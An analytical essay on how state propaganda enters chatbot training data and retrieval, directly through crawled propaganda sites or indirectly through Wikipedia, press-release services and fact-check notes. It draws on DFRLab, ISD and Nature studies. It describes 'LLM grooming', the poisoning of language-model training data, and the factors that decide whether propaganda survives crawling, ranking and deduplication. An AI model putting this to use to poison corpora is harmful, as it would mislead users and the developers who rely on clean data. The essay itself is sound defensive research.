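# Why trusted intermediaries may matter more than direct crawling of propaganda sites

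## How text from the web reaches a chatbot, by two routes

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini get most of their information about the world from text on the web. Some of that text is state propaganda, which a government or someone working for it publishes to influence opinion at home or abroad. Propaganda can reach a chatbot directly, when an AI developer collects pages from a propaganda site or when the chatbot opens such a page to answer a question. It can also arrive indirectly, when Wikipedia, a news aggregator or a press-release service repeats its claims and the chatbot gets them from there.

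Suppose a website dressed up as a small Baltic news outlet reports that a NATO fuel depot has poisoned the wells of a town called Karsmunde. (The town, the depot and the story are all invented.)

On the direct route, the article is copied by a crawler, a program that follows links and saves the pages it finds. Some months later, an AI developer discards most of the saved pages and trains a model on the rest. If the Karsmunde article is among the pages kept, the model processes its few hundred words once or twice, among trillions of others. When somebody asks the chatbot a year later whether the water in Karsmunde is safe, the answer may mention a fuel depot.

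The indirect route starts from the same article. A Wikipedia volunteer looking for recent news to expand the thin entry on Karsmunde finds the article and, in good faith, adds a sentence saying local media reported in 2024 that fuel from a nearby depot had contaminated the town's wells. The false claim now appears in the neutral tone of an encyclopedia, and only a footnote linking to the website shows where it came from. AI developers want Wikipedia in their training data, so the sentence goes in with the rest of the entry, and filters are unlikely to remove the page.

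Wikipedia entries link to propaganda sites. The Finnish company CheckFirst used Wikipedia's programming interface to collect articles that link to a large pro-Kremlin network, as *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) describes. The report comes from the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. Wikipedia is an example of a "trusted intermediary", a source that people or AI developers treat as reliable and that passes on material from others. Other examples are news aggregators, press-release services and fact-check notes, such as the Community Notes that X users attach to posts.

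### From web page to weights

The large language model behind a chatbot is essentially a very long list of numbers, called weights. Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, sets these weights. The training program takes a stretch of text, has the model predict the next token (a word or a piece of one), compares the prediction with the actual next token, and adjusts the weights slightly to make the right token more likely. It repeats this trillions of times, token by token. Later stages train the model to hold a conversation, but most of what it can state about Karsmunde without looking it up comes from pretraining.

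A model can reproduce some passages of its training text, although it keeps no copy of the article in the ordinary sense. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline*, published in April 2026, describes a test using a January 2023 article by the Russian state broadcaster RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Researchers typed the article's opening sentence into Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large Meta model with no conversational training, and the model completed the rest almost word for word.

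Much of the text for pretraining comes from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that has archived the web since 2008 and publishes a new crawl about once a month. *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Paris, Nagel and colleagues, 2026) reports that one month's crawl contained 2.14 billion pages from 33.1 million registered domains. Common Crawl says that filtered versions of its data supplied more than 80% of the training tokens for OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020. Nobody outside the companies that build today's leading models knows what share it supplies now, because the companies do not publish the makeup of their training data.

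Common Crawl's sample of the web is skewed toward well-connected sites. Its crawler tends to visit them first because it ranks addresses partly by how few links it takes to reach a site from other sites. The Mozilla Foundation (2024) points out that Common Crawl deliberately leaves hate speech in because some of its users study it. Cleaning the data is left to whoever trains a model.

FineWeb, a public training corpus from the company Hugging Face, is a fair example of how developers clean web text. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes how its makers filtered 96 Common Crawl snapshots down to 15 trillion tokens. They extracted the readable text from each page, then dropped addresses on a blocklist, pages that a language detector did not score as English, and pages full of repetition. Next they removed near-duplicates, and then pages that failed several other rules of thumb. The blocklist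 is meant to remove adult content, according to *GneissWeb* (2025). A stricter edition, FineWeb-Edu, adds a quality classifier, a small model that scores each page for educational value. This edition keeps 1.3 trillion tokens, or about 9% of the total, but neither the classifier nor the earlier steps test whether a page is true.

Deduplication, the removal of near-duplicate documents, matters a good deal for propaganda that works by copying. The usual method, MinHash, compares short runs of words across documents and drops documents that share most of them. Fifty copies of the Karsmunde story in the same English wording are reduced to about one. A French translation shares no such runs with the English original, so it counts as a new document. *A Survey of LLM × DATA* (2025) explains that FineWeb's makers deduplicated each monthly snapshot separately because doing it across all months at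 once brought little improvement over not deduplicating at all. An article that stays online for a year can therefore enter such a corpus several times. DFRLab found that Common Crawl had archived the RT biolab article at least 17 times in 2023. Meta does its own deduplication, so the number of those copies used to train Llama is unknown.

After cleaning the text, the developer decides which sources go into the pretraining mix and how large a share each one gets. A source's share of the mix need not match its share of the collected text. If a source makes up 1% of the collected text and the developer gives it 3% of the mix, training shows the model every sentence in that source about three times. Engineers call this upweighting.

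Besides drawing on their weights, many chatbots use retrieval: when asked a question, they search the web, fetch a few pages and write the answer from those. Text can reach the chatbot by either route during retrieval too, since the search may return the fake Baltic outlet or the Wikipedia entry that relied on it.

Cleaning up a search index is fairly easy because it stores each page separately under its own address, so an engineer can delete the page or block the whole domain. The model's weights have no separate entry for the Karsmunde article. Training on it changed a huge number of weights by tiny amounts, and the model uses those same weights for everything else. DFRLab claims that the only fix is to retrain the entire model, at great expense. It offers no test of that claim, and "only" is probably too strong, since a developer can train the model further to reject a particular falsehood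 once they know about it. On the indirect route, even the search index is harder to clean up, because blocking the fake outlet leaves the Wikipedia sentence in place.

### The Pravda network, LLM grooming and data voids

The best-documented source of such stories is the Pravda network, also known as Portal Kombat, which DFRLab and CheckFirst have linked to an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea. Its sites only republish material from RT, the news agency TASS and pro-Russian Telegram channels, which they translate by machine and post as local news. The American Sunlight Project's *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025) counted 97 sites and estimated, from a two-day sample of ten of them, that the network publishes more than 3.6 million articles a year. That estimate is likely too low, because the sample left out the site aimed at the United States,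 which alone posted 3,474 articles in two days, more than the ten sampled sites together.

In the same report, the American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, coined the term "LLM grooming" (LLM is short for large language model) for flooding the web to influence what models produce. The group infers this motive from two circumstances. The sites have no search function and scroll badly, which suggests they aren't meant for human readers, and the network appeared in February 2023, a few months after ChatGPT. The timing argument is weak, because a footnote in the report dates the network to early 2022, before ChatGPT existed. The group also allows for other motives, such as saturating the web until news sites and encyclopedias start to quote the material. That would be the indirect route, and it requires no plan to influence AI. An article in Lawfare makes the same distinction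 between chatbots repeating a laundered story by accident and deliberate attempts to corrupt them.

RT, TASS and the Chinese broadcaster CGTN are overt state media, meaning that a government owns, runs or funds them and they publish under their own names. A developer who wants them out of a corpus can quickly list their domains. The Pravda sites are covert copies, so someone has to expose them before a developer can list them. Once exposed, they are not especially hard to block. According to the American Sunlight Project's table, 137 of the network's 182 addresses were subdomains of a single domain in early 2025. Developers can block state media and exposed copies, but they will not block a trusted source such as Wikipedia.

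Lies about Karsmunde are easier to spread because it is a small place. *Data Voids* (Golebiewski and boyd, 2018) gave the name "data void" to search terms for which the available information is "limited, non-existent, or deeply problematic". Its example is Harrold-Oklaunion, a Texas community of roughly 500 people. A search for the name returned mostly software-generated pages of weather, property and phone listings, and Golebiewski and boyd judged that anyone with a new website and a little search optimisation could reach the first page of results. Fewer than 3% of Bing queries led anyone to the second page, so the first is nearly all that counts. Deleting the bad pages does not close a void, because new bad pages will appear unless good ones replace them.

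A chatbot that searches the web has the same problem. Data voids and grooming can work together to make chatbots cite Pravda sites, though they are often treated as competing explanations. Maristany de las Casas (2025), in *Talking points*, notes earlier research suggesting that hostile states may be deliberately targeting data voids.

### The thesis, and a way to count

The thesis is that a false claim changes chatbots' answers more when trusted intermediaries repeat it than when propaganda sites publish it, even though those sites carry it on far more pages. Its supporters can point out that developers have given trusted sources extra weight in training and modelled quality filters on curated sources, and that search engines rank trusted sites highly.

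Something similar happened to search engines before chatbots existed. After a gunman killed worshippers at a church in Sutherland Springs, Texas, in November 2017, agitators on Twitter and Reddit tried to link the town's name to "Antifa", the anti-fascist movement. Few people had ever searched for the town, so their posts had little competition in search results. Golebiewski and boyd recount that within hours *Newsweek* ran a headline attributing the Antifa story to far-right media. The results page cut the headline short, so searchers saw "'Antifa' Responsible for Sutherland Springs Murders…". Search engines give news outlets more weight than forum posts, so an article that only reported the rumour made it more visible.

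To compare the routes for a chatbot's training, it helps to multiply out the steps. For one claim on one route:

> effective exposures = pages carrying the claim × chance that a crawler copies a page × chance that the page survives filtering × times that training repeats it

The result is the expected number of times the claim appears in a model's training. The formula is a simplification for this comparison and does not come from any developer or paper. "Carrying" the claim means stating it as true or passing it on without denying it, so a page that debunks it does not count, even though it contains the same words. Deduplication is part of the filtering step.

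Suppose, using made-up numbers, that the network puts the Karsmunde story on 90 pages, the crawler copies one page in 30, filters keep one in ten of those, and training uses each remaining page once. That gives 90 × 1/30 × 1/10 × 1 = 0.3 exposures on average, so the story most likely never reaches the model. The Wikipedia sentence is on one page. If the crawler is certain to copy it, the filters are certain to keep it, and training repeats it five times, that gives 5 exposures. The direct route would need 1,500 pages to match that.

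For a one-off story about a small town, 1,500 pages is a lot. But by the American Sunlight Project's estimate, the whole network posts that many articles in under four hours, and a story that Moscow has pushed for years could easily exceed that number. The thesis therefore holds only if crawling, filtering and repetition favour trusted intermediaries by enough to outweigh the propaganda sites' lead in the first factor, which could be the case for obscure claims but not for famous ones.

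The formula treats every page as a separate draw, but with deduplication the ninetieth copy of an article has almost no chance of getting through if the first already has. The direct route's score is therefore lower than the multiplication suggests. On the indirect route, an editor may delete the sentence before the crawler arrives, which lowers the score, and other websites may copy the entry, which raises it. The number of exposures also doesn't measure influence, because how much a model learns from each one may depend on how the text looks and what else the corpus contains on the subject.

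The retrieval route has fewer steps. The chance that it spreads a false claim is the chance that the chatbot fetches a page carrying the claim, times the chance that it then repeats the claim as true. A chatbot can fetch such a page without repeating the claim. *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a peer-reviewed audit from 2025, put 13 questions built on Kremlin claims to four chatbots and collected 416 answers. Of these, 34 (about 8%) cited Pravda sites, but only four (about 1%) used the link to support the false claim. Neither percentage applies to ordinary use, because a chatbot may fetch pages without citing them and the questions were likely to draw out false claims.

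## What is left of propaganda sites after crawling and filtering

In the Karsmunde example, the crawler copied one page in 30 and the filters kept one in ten. Both rates are invented, and neither seems to have been measured for the Pravda network. But researchers have counted the network's pages in Common Crawl, and others have counted the state media pages left in FineWeb after cleaning, so we can roughly estimate how much propaganda survives direct crawling and filtering.

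### How Common Crawl spends its page budget

Common Crawl could archive more pages than it does. In a mid-2023 interview for *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data* (Baack, 2024), its director said that they stop at about three billion pages a month because a crawl ten times that size would reach into lower-ranked pages and bring back more junk. The November 2025 crawl held 2.29 billion pages from 36.8 million registered domains (Vaughan, 2025, *November 2025 Crawl and Web Graphs*). That is about 62 pages per domain on average, so the crawler probably misses most pages on a site that has hundreds of thousands.

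Links decide who gets the places. Common Crawl scores each domain by its harmonic centrality, which Common Crawl's *cc-webgraph-statistics* defines like this:

> H(v) = sum of 1/d(v,u) over all other domains u

Here d(v,u) is the number of links on the shortest path between the two domains, counting, according to Baack, only paths that lead to v. A domain that links straight to v adds 1 to its score, and a domain two links away adds 1/2. The crawler gives every page the score of its domain, then adjusts it for how recently it last fetched that page, so new pages and those not fetched for a long time move up the queue. It takes the highest-scoring pages until it fills its monthly quota, so there is no fixed minimum score. A newly registered propaganda site that nobody links to has a score of about zero, and the crawler may never visit it.

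Common Crawl doesn't copy high-scoring domains completely either. It notes that highly ranked domains tend to be underrepresented, because its crawler obeys site owners' restrictions and tries not to overload their servers. For example, any one crawl has only some of Wikipedia's articles.

Site owners can help or block the crawler through robots.txt, a text file that tells crawlers which parts of a site they may visit. The file can also point to a sitemap, a list of the site's page addresses, which saves the crawler from finding them link by link. Common Crawl's *Frequently Asked Questions* confirm that its crawler uses sitemaps listed there. The Pravda network's English-language site has one, and DFRLab says this is part of the reason the network appears in the archive. A sitemap probably doesn't replace links, though. In its notes on the late-2018 crawls, Common Crawl said it sampled sitemaps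 only from hosts in the 60 million highest-ranking domains. If that rule still holds, most domains would qualify, since the domain graph released in November 2025 had about 100 million.

Most sites that use robots.txt to block AI crawlers are not propaganda sites. In *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) collected the robots.txt files of 3,668 news outlets rated by the website Media Bias/Fact Check. Of the outlets rated "high" for factual reporting, 55.4% blocked GPTBot, the crawler OpenAI uses to gather training data, compared with 3.7% of those rated "low". These figures are for OpenAI's crawler, not Common Crawl's, but websites among the million most visited block the two at similar rates (10.6% and 9.5%). The effect also appears in the training dataset FineWeb, where the share of tokens from high-rated outlets fell from 0.46%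 to 0.26% between the 2020 and 2025 releases.

This skew is probably worse in public corpora than in those of the richest developers. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that the *Washington Post*, the *Wall Street Journal* and *Le Monde*, among others, allowed OpenAI's crawlers under licensing deals while blocking everyone else's.

### Links from reputable sites

Under this ranking, one link from a widely linked newspaper can raise a propaganda site's score far more than links from many obscure sister sites. Suppose 100,000 domains link to a newspaper, and the newspaper links once to the fake Baltic outlet that made up the Karsmunde story. The newspaper adds 1 to the outlet's score. The 100,000 domains are now two links away from the outlet, and if they had no path to it before, they add 1/2 each, or 50,000 in total. A hundred sister sites that nobody else links to would add 100 in total.

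Harmonic centrality is fairly hard to cheat with link farms, which are clusters of junk sites that link to one another, but it doesn't protect against a journalist who links to a propaganda site by mistake. Burns (2026), who works for Common Crawl, tells website owners in *How SEOs Are Using Common Crawl's Web Graph Data* that one link from a site deep in the web's core could do more for their score than dozens from isolated sites. Common Crawl scores whole domains, and most of the Pravda network's addresses are subdomains of a single domain, so a link to the network's page for one country should raise the crawl priority of its pages for the others.

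Many reputable sites have provided such links. *Link by link* (2025), from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a group that tracks extremism and disinformation, found 919 sites outside the Pravda network that linked to one of its articles between July 2024 and July 2025. ISD analysts read one linking page from each of the 303 English-language sites and judged that 81% of these pages treated the Pravda article as a credible source, while only 3% explained that it came from a Russia-aligned operation. More than three quarters of the pages came from commentary sites, many of them presumably obscure, but *The Atlantic*, *Politico* and *Forbes* also cited the network as if it were an ordinary news source.

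A ranking based on link distances counts a link the same way whether or not it comes with a warning. ISD lists the Atlantic Council, DFRLab's parent organisation, among the few that described the network properly, but such a ranking would treat its links the same as those in *Forbes*.

The timing suggests that the links may bring in the crawler. Common Crawl began to archive the English-language Pravda site much faster in November 2024, a few months into the period ISD studied, and DFRLab guesses that the domain had become more valuable to the crawler. But neither group compared the domain's score before and after the links appeared, and the site's rapid growth and its sitemap could also explain the faster archiving.

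Some of the links may not count towards crawl priority. Website owners can tag a link "nofollow" to ask search engines not to treat it as an endorsement, and they often tag links added by outsiders, as in comment sections and open encyclopedias. Common Crawl says its crawler honours the tag but doesn't say whether tagged links still count in the domain ranking. If they don't, a Pravda link in *Forbes* could raise the network's crawl priority more than one in a Wikipedia footnote.

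So the two routes are not fully separate. A trusted site that cites a propaganda page passes on the claim, which is the indirect route, and the citation may also lead the crawler to thousands of other pages on the propaganda site. If any of those pages reach a model, they do so by the direct route, although the crawler found them through an intermediary.

### Blank pages and copied pages

A page can be in the crawl and still contribute no text. Many websites send the browser an almost empty page and a JavaScript program that fetches and displays the article. Common Crawl's crawler saves the page as it first arrives and doesn't run the program, so the archived copy lacks the article.

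Glassbridge is a set of Chinese public relations firms that, according to Google's threat analysts, put out Chinese state media content under other names. Many of the group's sites are in Common Crawl, but DFRLab spot-checked several of their pages there and found no article text. The firms had picked a website template that loads articles with JavaScript, which Common Crawl doesn't run, so they kept their articles out of its data, apparently by accident. A developer whose crawler runs JavaScript would still collect the articles, so this protects only models trained on Common Crawl or similar raw copies.

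Deduplication then removes much of the Pravda network's output, because its portals publish nothing original, as DFRLab's *Russia’s so-called “Pravda” network expands worldwide* (2025) describes. If RT and thirty portals carry the same English text in one month, about one copy survives, and whose copy it is makes little difference to the model's training.

A network like this therefore gains little from publishing more copies in one language, but a lot from adding languages and stories. The network has been adding languages, though possibly for reasons unrelated to AI.

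### DFRLab's audit

DFRLab's April 2026 audit is the most detailed look so far at what gets through. The number of English-language Pravda pages in Common Crawl rose from 37 in November 2024 to about 40,000 in November 2025.

The 40,000 pages built up over many crawls, yet they would make up less than 0.002% of the November 2025 crawl alone. They are also a small part of what the network published. At the pace the American Sunlight Project measured, the site aimed at the United States alone would post more than 600,000 articles a year. On that crude comparison, the crawler saved about one article in 16, so the hypothetical one in 30 wasn't absurd. DFRLab also found from the site's sitemap that the number of published pages was growing much faster than the number of archived ones.

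DFRLab calls the total "paltry" but claims it will "almost certainly" skew future models on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy. The audit does not test this claim, and could hardly have done so yet. The team needed a large model without conversational training, because that training hides what a model has memorised, and few developers release such models. The team used Llama 3.1 405B Base, whose training data ends in December 2023, before the network had published most of its articles.

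The team therefore ran its completion test on older material:

| Material | What Common Crawl holds | What the model reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| RT article on "biolabs" in Ukraine, January 2023 | At least 17 captures in 2023 | Almost the whole article, nearly word for word |
| Reliable Russian News (RRN), a site run by the Russian operation Doppelgänger | Nearly 10,000 pages by the end of 2023 | Nothing |
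| Glassbridge news pages | Empty shells, in the pages checked | Nothing |
| CGTN press release about a documentary on the Iraq War | Readable text | Almost the whole release, nearly word for word |

The model showed strong signs of having memorized one article from RT, an overt state broadcaster, but the test found no sign that it had memorized any of the thousands of pages from RRN, a covert site. DFRLab thinks the 17 captures of the RT article probably explain the RT result. This is plausible, because models recite text more readily when it appears many times in their training data. But other websites reprint RT, so the article may also have been in the training data outside those captures.

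DFRLab takes the RRN result as evidence that text in Common Crawl doesn't necessarily end up in the training data. That's true, and Meta does filter the web text it uses, but the experiment can't show that Meta filtered out RRN. It detects only text that the model can reproduce, and a model trained on an article once or twice usually can't reproduce it, though it may still have learned something from the contents. If Common Crawl had captured each RRN article only once or twice, the test could have found nothing even if Meta had trained on all of them.

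The press release best supports the thesis. In March 2023, during the second Summit for Democracy, CGTN's English channel issued a release promoting *The Legacy of War*, its documentary for the twentieth anniversary of the Iraq War. It used PR Newswire, a commercial service that sends announcements to news organisations and websites. Llama still gave the correct title when the researchers varied the model's settings. So Chinese state media content reached the weights of a major American model through a trusted intermediary, while the Glassbridge news pages failed.

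This is ambiguous evidence for the indirect route, though, because Glassbridge sites also host press releases, and unlike their news pages, these load as plain text that Common Crawl can read. The model could have learned the release from PR Newswire, from a news site that reprinted it, or, by the direct route, from a Glassbridge site, and DFRLab doesn't establish which. The model also recalled phone numbers and addresses from announcements by PR firms linked to Glassbridge, which suggests that Meta's filters did not remove dull promotional text, whatever its source. And a press release that names CGTN as its sender is a milder form of laundering than a false claim in an encyclopedia.

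This evidence comes from a handful of texts and one model, Llama 3.1. DFRLab acknowledges that the model is roughly two generations behind the leading systems and that prompting it to complete known texts can't reconstruct its training set.

### State media under their own names

Covert sites are only part of the direct route, and the RT result suggests they may be the less important part. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) measured the other part, state and public media. They started from State Media Monitor, a database that rates these outlets worldwide by how much control the government has over them. A language model suggested each outlet's web address, and they checked the suggestions by hand, ending up with 1,183 addresses. They then extracted every page under those addresses from FineWeb and FineWeb-2, its counterpart for languages other than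 English. The resulting dataset, WorldStateMedia, has 118 million articles from 136 countries in 114 languages.

After crawling, rule-based cleaning and monthly deduplication, state media supplied 0.19% of the remaining English pages in the latest 2025 crawl, down from 0.36% in 2013. A quality classifier, like the one behind FineWeb-Edu, would remove more pages. The mix of state media changed more than its overall share. Li and colleagues sorted the outlets into "controlled" ones, such as RT and Xinhua, and "independent" ones, such as the BBC. The controlled share of state media pages rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025.

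Multiplying the percentages shows that controlled outlets' share of all English pages rose only modestly, from about 0.14% in 2013 to about 0.18% in 2025. The share from independent state media fell from about 0.22% to about 0.01%.

The controlled share rose in two steps. In late 2016, the number of controlled pages more than doubled while the number of independent pages held steady. From 2024, independent pages fell several-fold while controlled pages changed much less. Li and colleagues attribute this drop to publishers blocking crawlers, which is consistent with Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's robots.txt data. The second rise therefore came mainly from the loss of pages from the BBC and similar publishers.

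The number of pages counted as controlled depends on which year's labels are used. State Media Monitor moved the US Agency for Global Media, the parent of Voice of America and Radio Free Europe, from independent to controlled in 2025, and Li and colleagues applied the 2025 labels to every year. The United States has 15.7 million pages in the English data, more than any other country. Under the 2025 labels, 58.3% of them count as controlled, or about 9 million, which is more than Russia's 8.26 million. Under the labels of 2024 or earlier, none would. The overall trend still holds with the 2022 labels, under which the controlled share goes from 33% to 82%.

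"Controlled" describes who runs an outlet, and many of the pages are harmless. One sample article in the paper, from a South African outlet, is about a forthcoming album by the Afrobeats singer Davido. Nobody has counted how many of the 118 million articles contain a false or slanted claim, so the corpus figures are an upper limit on the propaganda from these outlets' own web addresses. They exclude state media text that appears at any other address, including everything on the Pravda sites.

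Direct crawling of state media seems to matter far more in small languages. State media supply 17.8% of the Uyghur pages in FineWeb-2 and 7.8% of the Belarusian ones, because there is little else on the web in those languages. Russian and Chinese state media publish enormous amounts in their own languages, but there is so much other text that they supply only 1.0% and 0.2% of the pages. The state media share can also overstate how much comes from controlled outlets. Only about 59% of the Uyghur state media pages are labeled "controlled" (and none "independent"), so pages known to come from controlled outlets are closer to 10% of all Uyghur pages. It is unclear how much of that comes from Beijing, since Radio Free Asia, one of the reclassified American broadcasters, also has a Uyghur service. The same calculation gives a little under 5% for Belarusian. Norwegian Nynorsk has almost the same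 state media share as Belarusian, 7.7%, but all of it comes from independent outlets.

WorldStateMedia also shows how often articles repeat in a corpus deduplicated month by month. The 79 million English articles come from only 21 million distinct addresses, so the average English state media article appears nearly four times. Li and colleagues checked 3,000 articles with repeated addresses and found that 59% had exactly the same text each time, while the others differed only in things like headers and footers. A developer who trains on all of English FineWeb therefore gives RT extra weight without meaning to, repeating its articles almost as often as the Karsmunde example repeated Wikipedia (five times). Using only a few months of crawls reduces the repeats, and other languages have hardly any (39 million articles from 37 million addresses).

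Direct crawling captures far more pages from open state outlets than from covert propaganda networks. The latest crawl in English FineWeb has roughly 350,000 pages from state-controlled outlets after filtering. The English-language Pravda sites had about 40,000 pages in all of Common Crawl by November 2025, before any filtering. These numbers support the thesis for covert networks, because the crawler's budget excludes most of their pages and deduplication removes many of the rest. But they count against it for state outlets, because Moscow can get a favourite story into a training corpus by publishing it openly on RT, without the Pravda network or a Wikipedia editor.

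A developer could match a corpus against Li and colleagues' 1,183 addresses and drop the outlets it didn't want, but this only helps if developers do it. FineWeb, which anyone can download and train on, still contains 8.26 million English pages from Russian state outlets.

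## How claims pass from propaganda sites into trusted pages

When the Wikipedia volunteer expanded the Karsmunde entry, they added a sentence repeating the fake Baltic outlet's claim that fuel had contaminated the town's wells, and a footnote linking to the outlet. A model can learn the claim from the sentence, but it can learn very little from the link, because text extraction usually drops the address behind a footnote and leaves, at best, an article title and the outlet's name.

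Framing, meaning the choice of words, emphasis and context, can also pass into trusted pages. Suppose another editor changes no facts in the entry, but moves the paragraph on the depot to the top, calls the depot a "foreign base" and adds a long quotation from a Russian diplomat. A fact-checker would find no false statement, yet a model trained on the entry would learn to associate Karsmunde with foreign troops and Russian complaints about them. Sometimes whole passages are copied, for example when a news aggregator reprints three paragraphs of the outlet's article under its own name. The copy includes both the claim and the framing, and if enough sites publish the same passage, a model may be able to recite it, as Llama 3.1 recited the RT article on biolabs.

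A program can count links by searching for a web address, and it can count copied wording almost as easily. Somebody has to read the pages to count false claims or slanted framings. The published numbers for the Pravda network are therefore mostly about links, which affect what a model learns less than copied wording, claims or framings do.

### Links on Wikipedia

In March 2025, DFRLab and CheckFirst reported that 1,672 Wikipedia pages in 44 languages contained 1,907 links to 162 of the network's sites. The Russian edition had 922 links and the Ukrainian edition 580, together almost four fifths of the total. The English edition had 133, the French 28 and the German 19. Editors added such links much faster after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022.

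The site they linked to most was crimea-news.com, which DFRLab considers the first version of the network. DFRLab dates the network to 2014, much earlier than the American Sunlight Project does. On the Russian edition, the pages with links were mostly biographies, chronologies and articles on regional politics. On the Ukrainian edition, they were largely about the war, including Russian military losses, and used blunt words such as "invasion". The Ukrainian links do not look like successful Kremlin propaganda, because Russia does not regularly publish its combat deaths, and a Ukrainian editor who cites a Pravda site for the death of a Russian officer has probably spread something Moscow would rather keep quiet.

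DFRLab and CheckFirst didn't count how many of the 1,907 links were cited for false statements, and nobody else seems to have done so. They collected the addresses and used a language model to sort the articles by topic, which doesn't require fact-checking. The number of false statements could be small. The number of Pravda claims that passed through could also exceed the number of links, because an editor can repeat a Pravda story while citing a blog that copied it, or citing nothing.

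The two groups' conclusions go well beyond this. CheckFirst's summary of its findings, *“Pravda” Network*, claims that the network "aims (and succeeds)" at polluting language models and Wikipedia. The Atlantic Council says the "direct consequence" is that Western audiences are exposed to pro-Kremlin messages through chatbots trained on material such as Wikipedia. To show that, someone would have to find the false sentences and then show that a model had learned them. DFRLab also reads the overlap between biographies in several languages as a sign of coordination, but Wikipedia volunteers often translate articles from one edition into another and tend to keep the footnotes.

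An older case, separate from the counts of Pravda links, provides some evidence of slanted framing on Wikipedia. Euromaidan Press' *A network of shadowy editors promoted Russian narratives about Ukraine war* (2022) describes an analysis of 86 editors whom Wikipedia had blocked for breaking its rules. Through small changes, these editors made pro-Western accounts seem less objective and pro-Kremlin accounts more so, added historical background that favoured Russia, and put Kremlin quotations and press releases into articles. They also inserted links to Russian state media, and a search for web addresses would have caught only those links. The analysts studied editors whom Wikipedia had already caught, so their work doesn't show how many similar edits went unnoticed.

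### Community Notes and news sites

On X, links to the Pravda network often come from people warning others about it. DFRLab and CheckFirst found 153 Community Notes that cited Pravda sites between late 2023 and early 2025. About 110 contained counter-evidence, and about 70 labeled the content they were attached to as fake or fabricated. About 25 concerned a single February 2025 campaign of fabricated "E! News" videos, which claimed that Ukraine had secretly paid Angelina Jolie, Ben Stiller and Jean-Claude Van Damme. The note writers pointed out that the real E! News had no such videos and that the forgers had misspelled Van Damme's name.

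So a count of links in fact-check notes mostly measures debunking, and doesn't measure what a model learns from a debunked claim. DFRLab adds that some notes used Pravda pages to justify pro-Kremlin claims, but doesn't say how many. The 110 notes with counter-evidence can't be used to work out the number, because they could include notes that "correct" a true post with a Pravda article. There are also few notes compared with the posts they could have corrected. CheckFirst's monitoring tool captured 2,018 posts promoting the network's main site in just over two months of early 2025, and that was only a sample.

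ISD's study of outside websites comes closer to showing that people believed the material. It found that 81% of pages treated a Pravda article as credible, 11% mentioned that the source was Russian but not that it belonged to an influence operation, 5% had the link only somewhere peripheral, such as the comment section, and 3% explained the operation. The 11% included pages from *The Washington Post* and *Newsweek*. ISD also found that 34 of the sites that cited the network as a reliable source had more than a million visits a month.

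In ISD's data, the average page with a proper warning drew more than 1,000 likes, shares and similar reactions on social media, while the average page with an uncritical citation drew about 90. ISD describes the pages with warnings as less popular based on total reactions, which were roughly 9,500 for those pages and more than 22,000 for the uncritical ones. But only about nine of the 303 pages (3%) had proper warnings, while about 245 (81%) were uncritical. Most of the uncritical citations seem to be on pages that few people share.

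ISD coded how each page treated its source, but a page can treat a bad source as credible while borrowing something true from it. For example, a reporter who needs a quotation from Vladimir Putin may find an accurate one in a Pravda copy of a TASS story. However, about 40% of the pages mentioned Russia or Ukraine in the headline, and ISD says many of these echoed narratives from the Pravda article they linked to, such as criticism of the Ukrainian government and of Western aid to Kyiv. This suggests that pages pick up the network's framing more often than its outright inventions. The framing may not have come from the network, though, since a blogger who already opposed aid to Ukraine may have looked for a link to support his view.

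Fewer than 20% of the pages belonged to news outlets, fact-checkers, universities or non-profits. Only these can reasonably be called trusted intermediaries, and ISD doesn't report separately how many of them passed on a false claim.

### Chinese state wording on other people's websites

The best evidence that propaganda spreads through other people's pages comes from China, where researchers could compare the text itself. For *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues collected two sets of what they call state-coordinated text. One was 530,694 newspaper articles from 2012 to 2022 that an earlier project had traced to scripts the central government ordered newspapers to print. The other was 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches users Xi Jinping Thought.

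They then searched for this text in CulturaX, a public training corpus built from Common Crawl data, with 189.5 million Chinese documents. For each document they listed every run of five consecutive words and compared the list with the lists for the state texts, using a measure called cosine similarity. If no run occurs twice in the same text, it comes to this:

> similarity = shared runs ÷ √(runs in the web page × runs in the state article)

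Two texts counted as a match if they scored at least 0.2. Texts with 500 runs each reach that score if they share 100. To check the cut-off, two research assistants read pairs of texts that scored between 0.2 and 0.3. One judged that 85.6% of the pairs showed copying, from each other or from a common source, and the other judged that 94.8% did.

More than 3.1 million documents matched, which is 1.64% of the Chinese part of CulturaX. The rate was far higher among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, ranging from 3.28% to 23.98%, and was highest for plenary meetings of the Communist Party's Central Committee. Documents that mentioned football or the weather matched at about the overall rate. Rates were higher still in a broader comparison with articles from the state news agency Xinhua and transcripts of the main evening television news.

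Only 12.2% of the matching documents came from a known government or news domain, compared with 7.64% of Chinese documents in general. The true share is probably higher, because Waight and colleagues checked against a list of 3,383 mainland news websites and warn that it may have missed some. Two of the five datasets in CulturaX also lack reliable web addresses, so the domain figures cover only the other 141.1 million documents, according to the project's web page, *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?*

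A site owned by the Communist Party's Beijing committee has the most matching documents (4,059), followed by Xinhua's site (3,333). The top ten domains also include a biotech company (1,892), a site for reading novels (1,598) and a machine manufacturer (1,571). Together, the ten have about 21,000 matching documents, under 1% of the total, so most of the matching text is spread thinly across a huge number of other sites.

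This is good evidence that text is copied, but poor evidence that it passes through trusted intermediaries. Much of it reaches the corpus through ordinary websites that nobody has rated, such as a machine manufacturer's, which are neither state outlets nor sources that anybody treats as reliable. Most of the matching documents share only some passages rather than reprinting whole articles, often because one web page collects several unrelated items. Waight and colleagues think most matches are more likely to come from standard official phrases that have spread across the Chinese internet than from direct crawling of newspapers that had to print the scripts. For example, a company that announces its staff have studied the latest party congress will use the official phrases whether or not anyone ordered it to.

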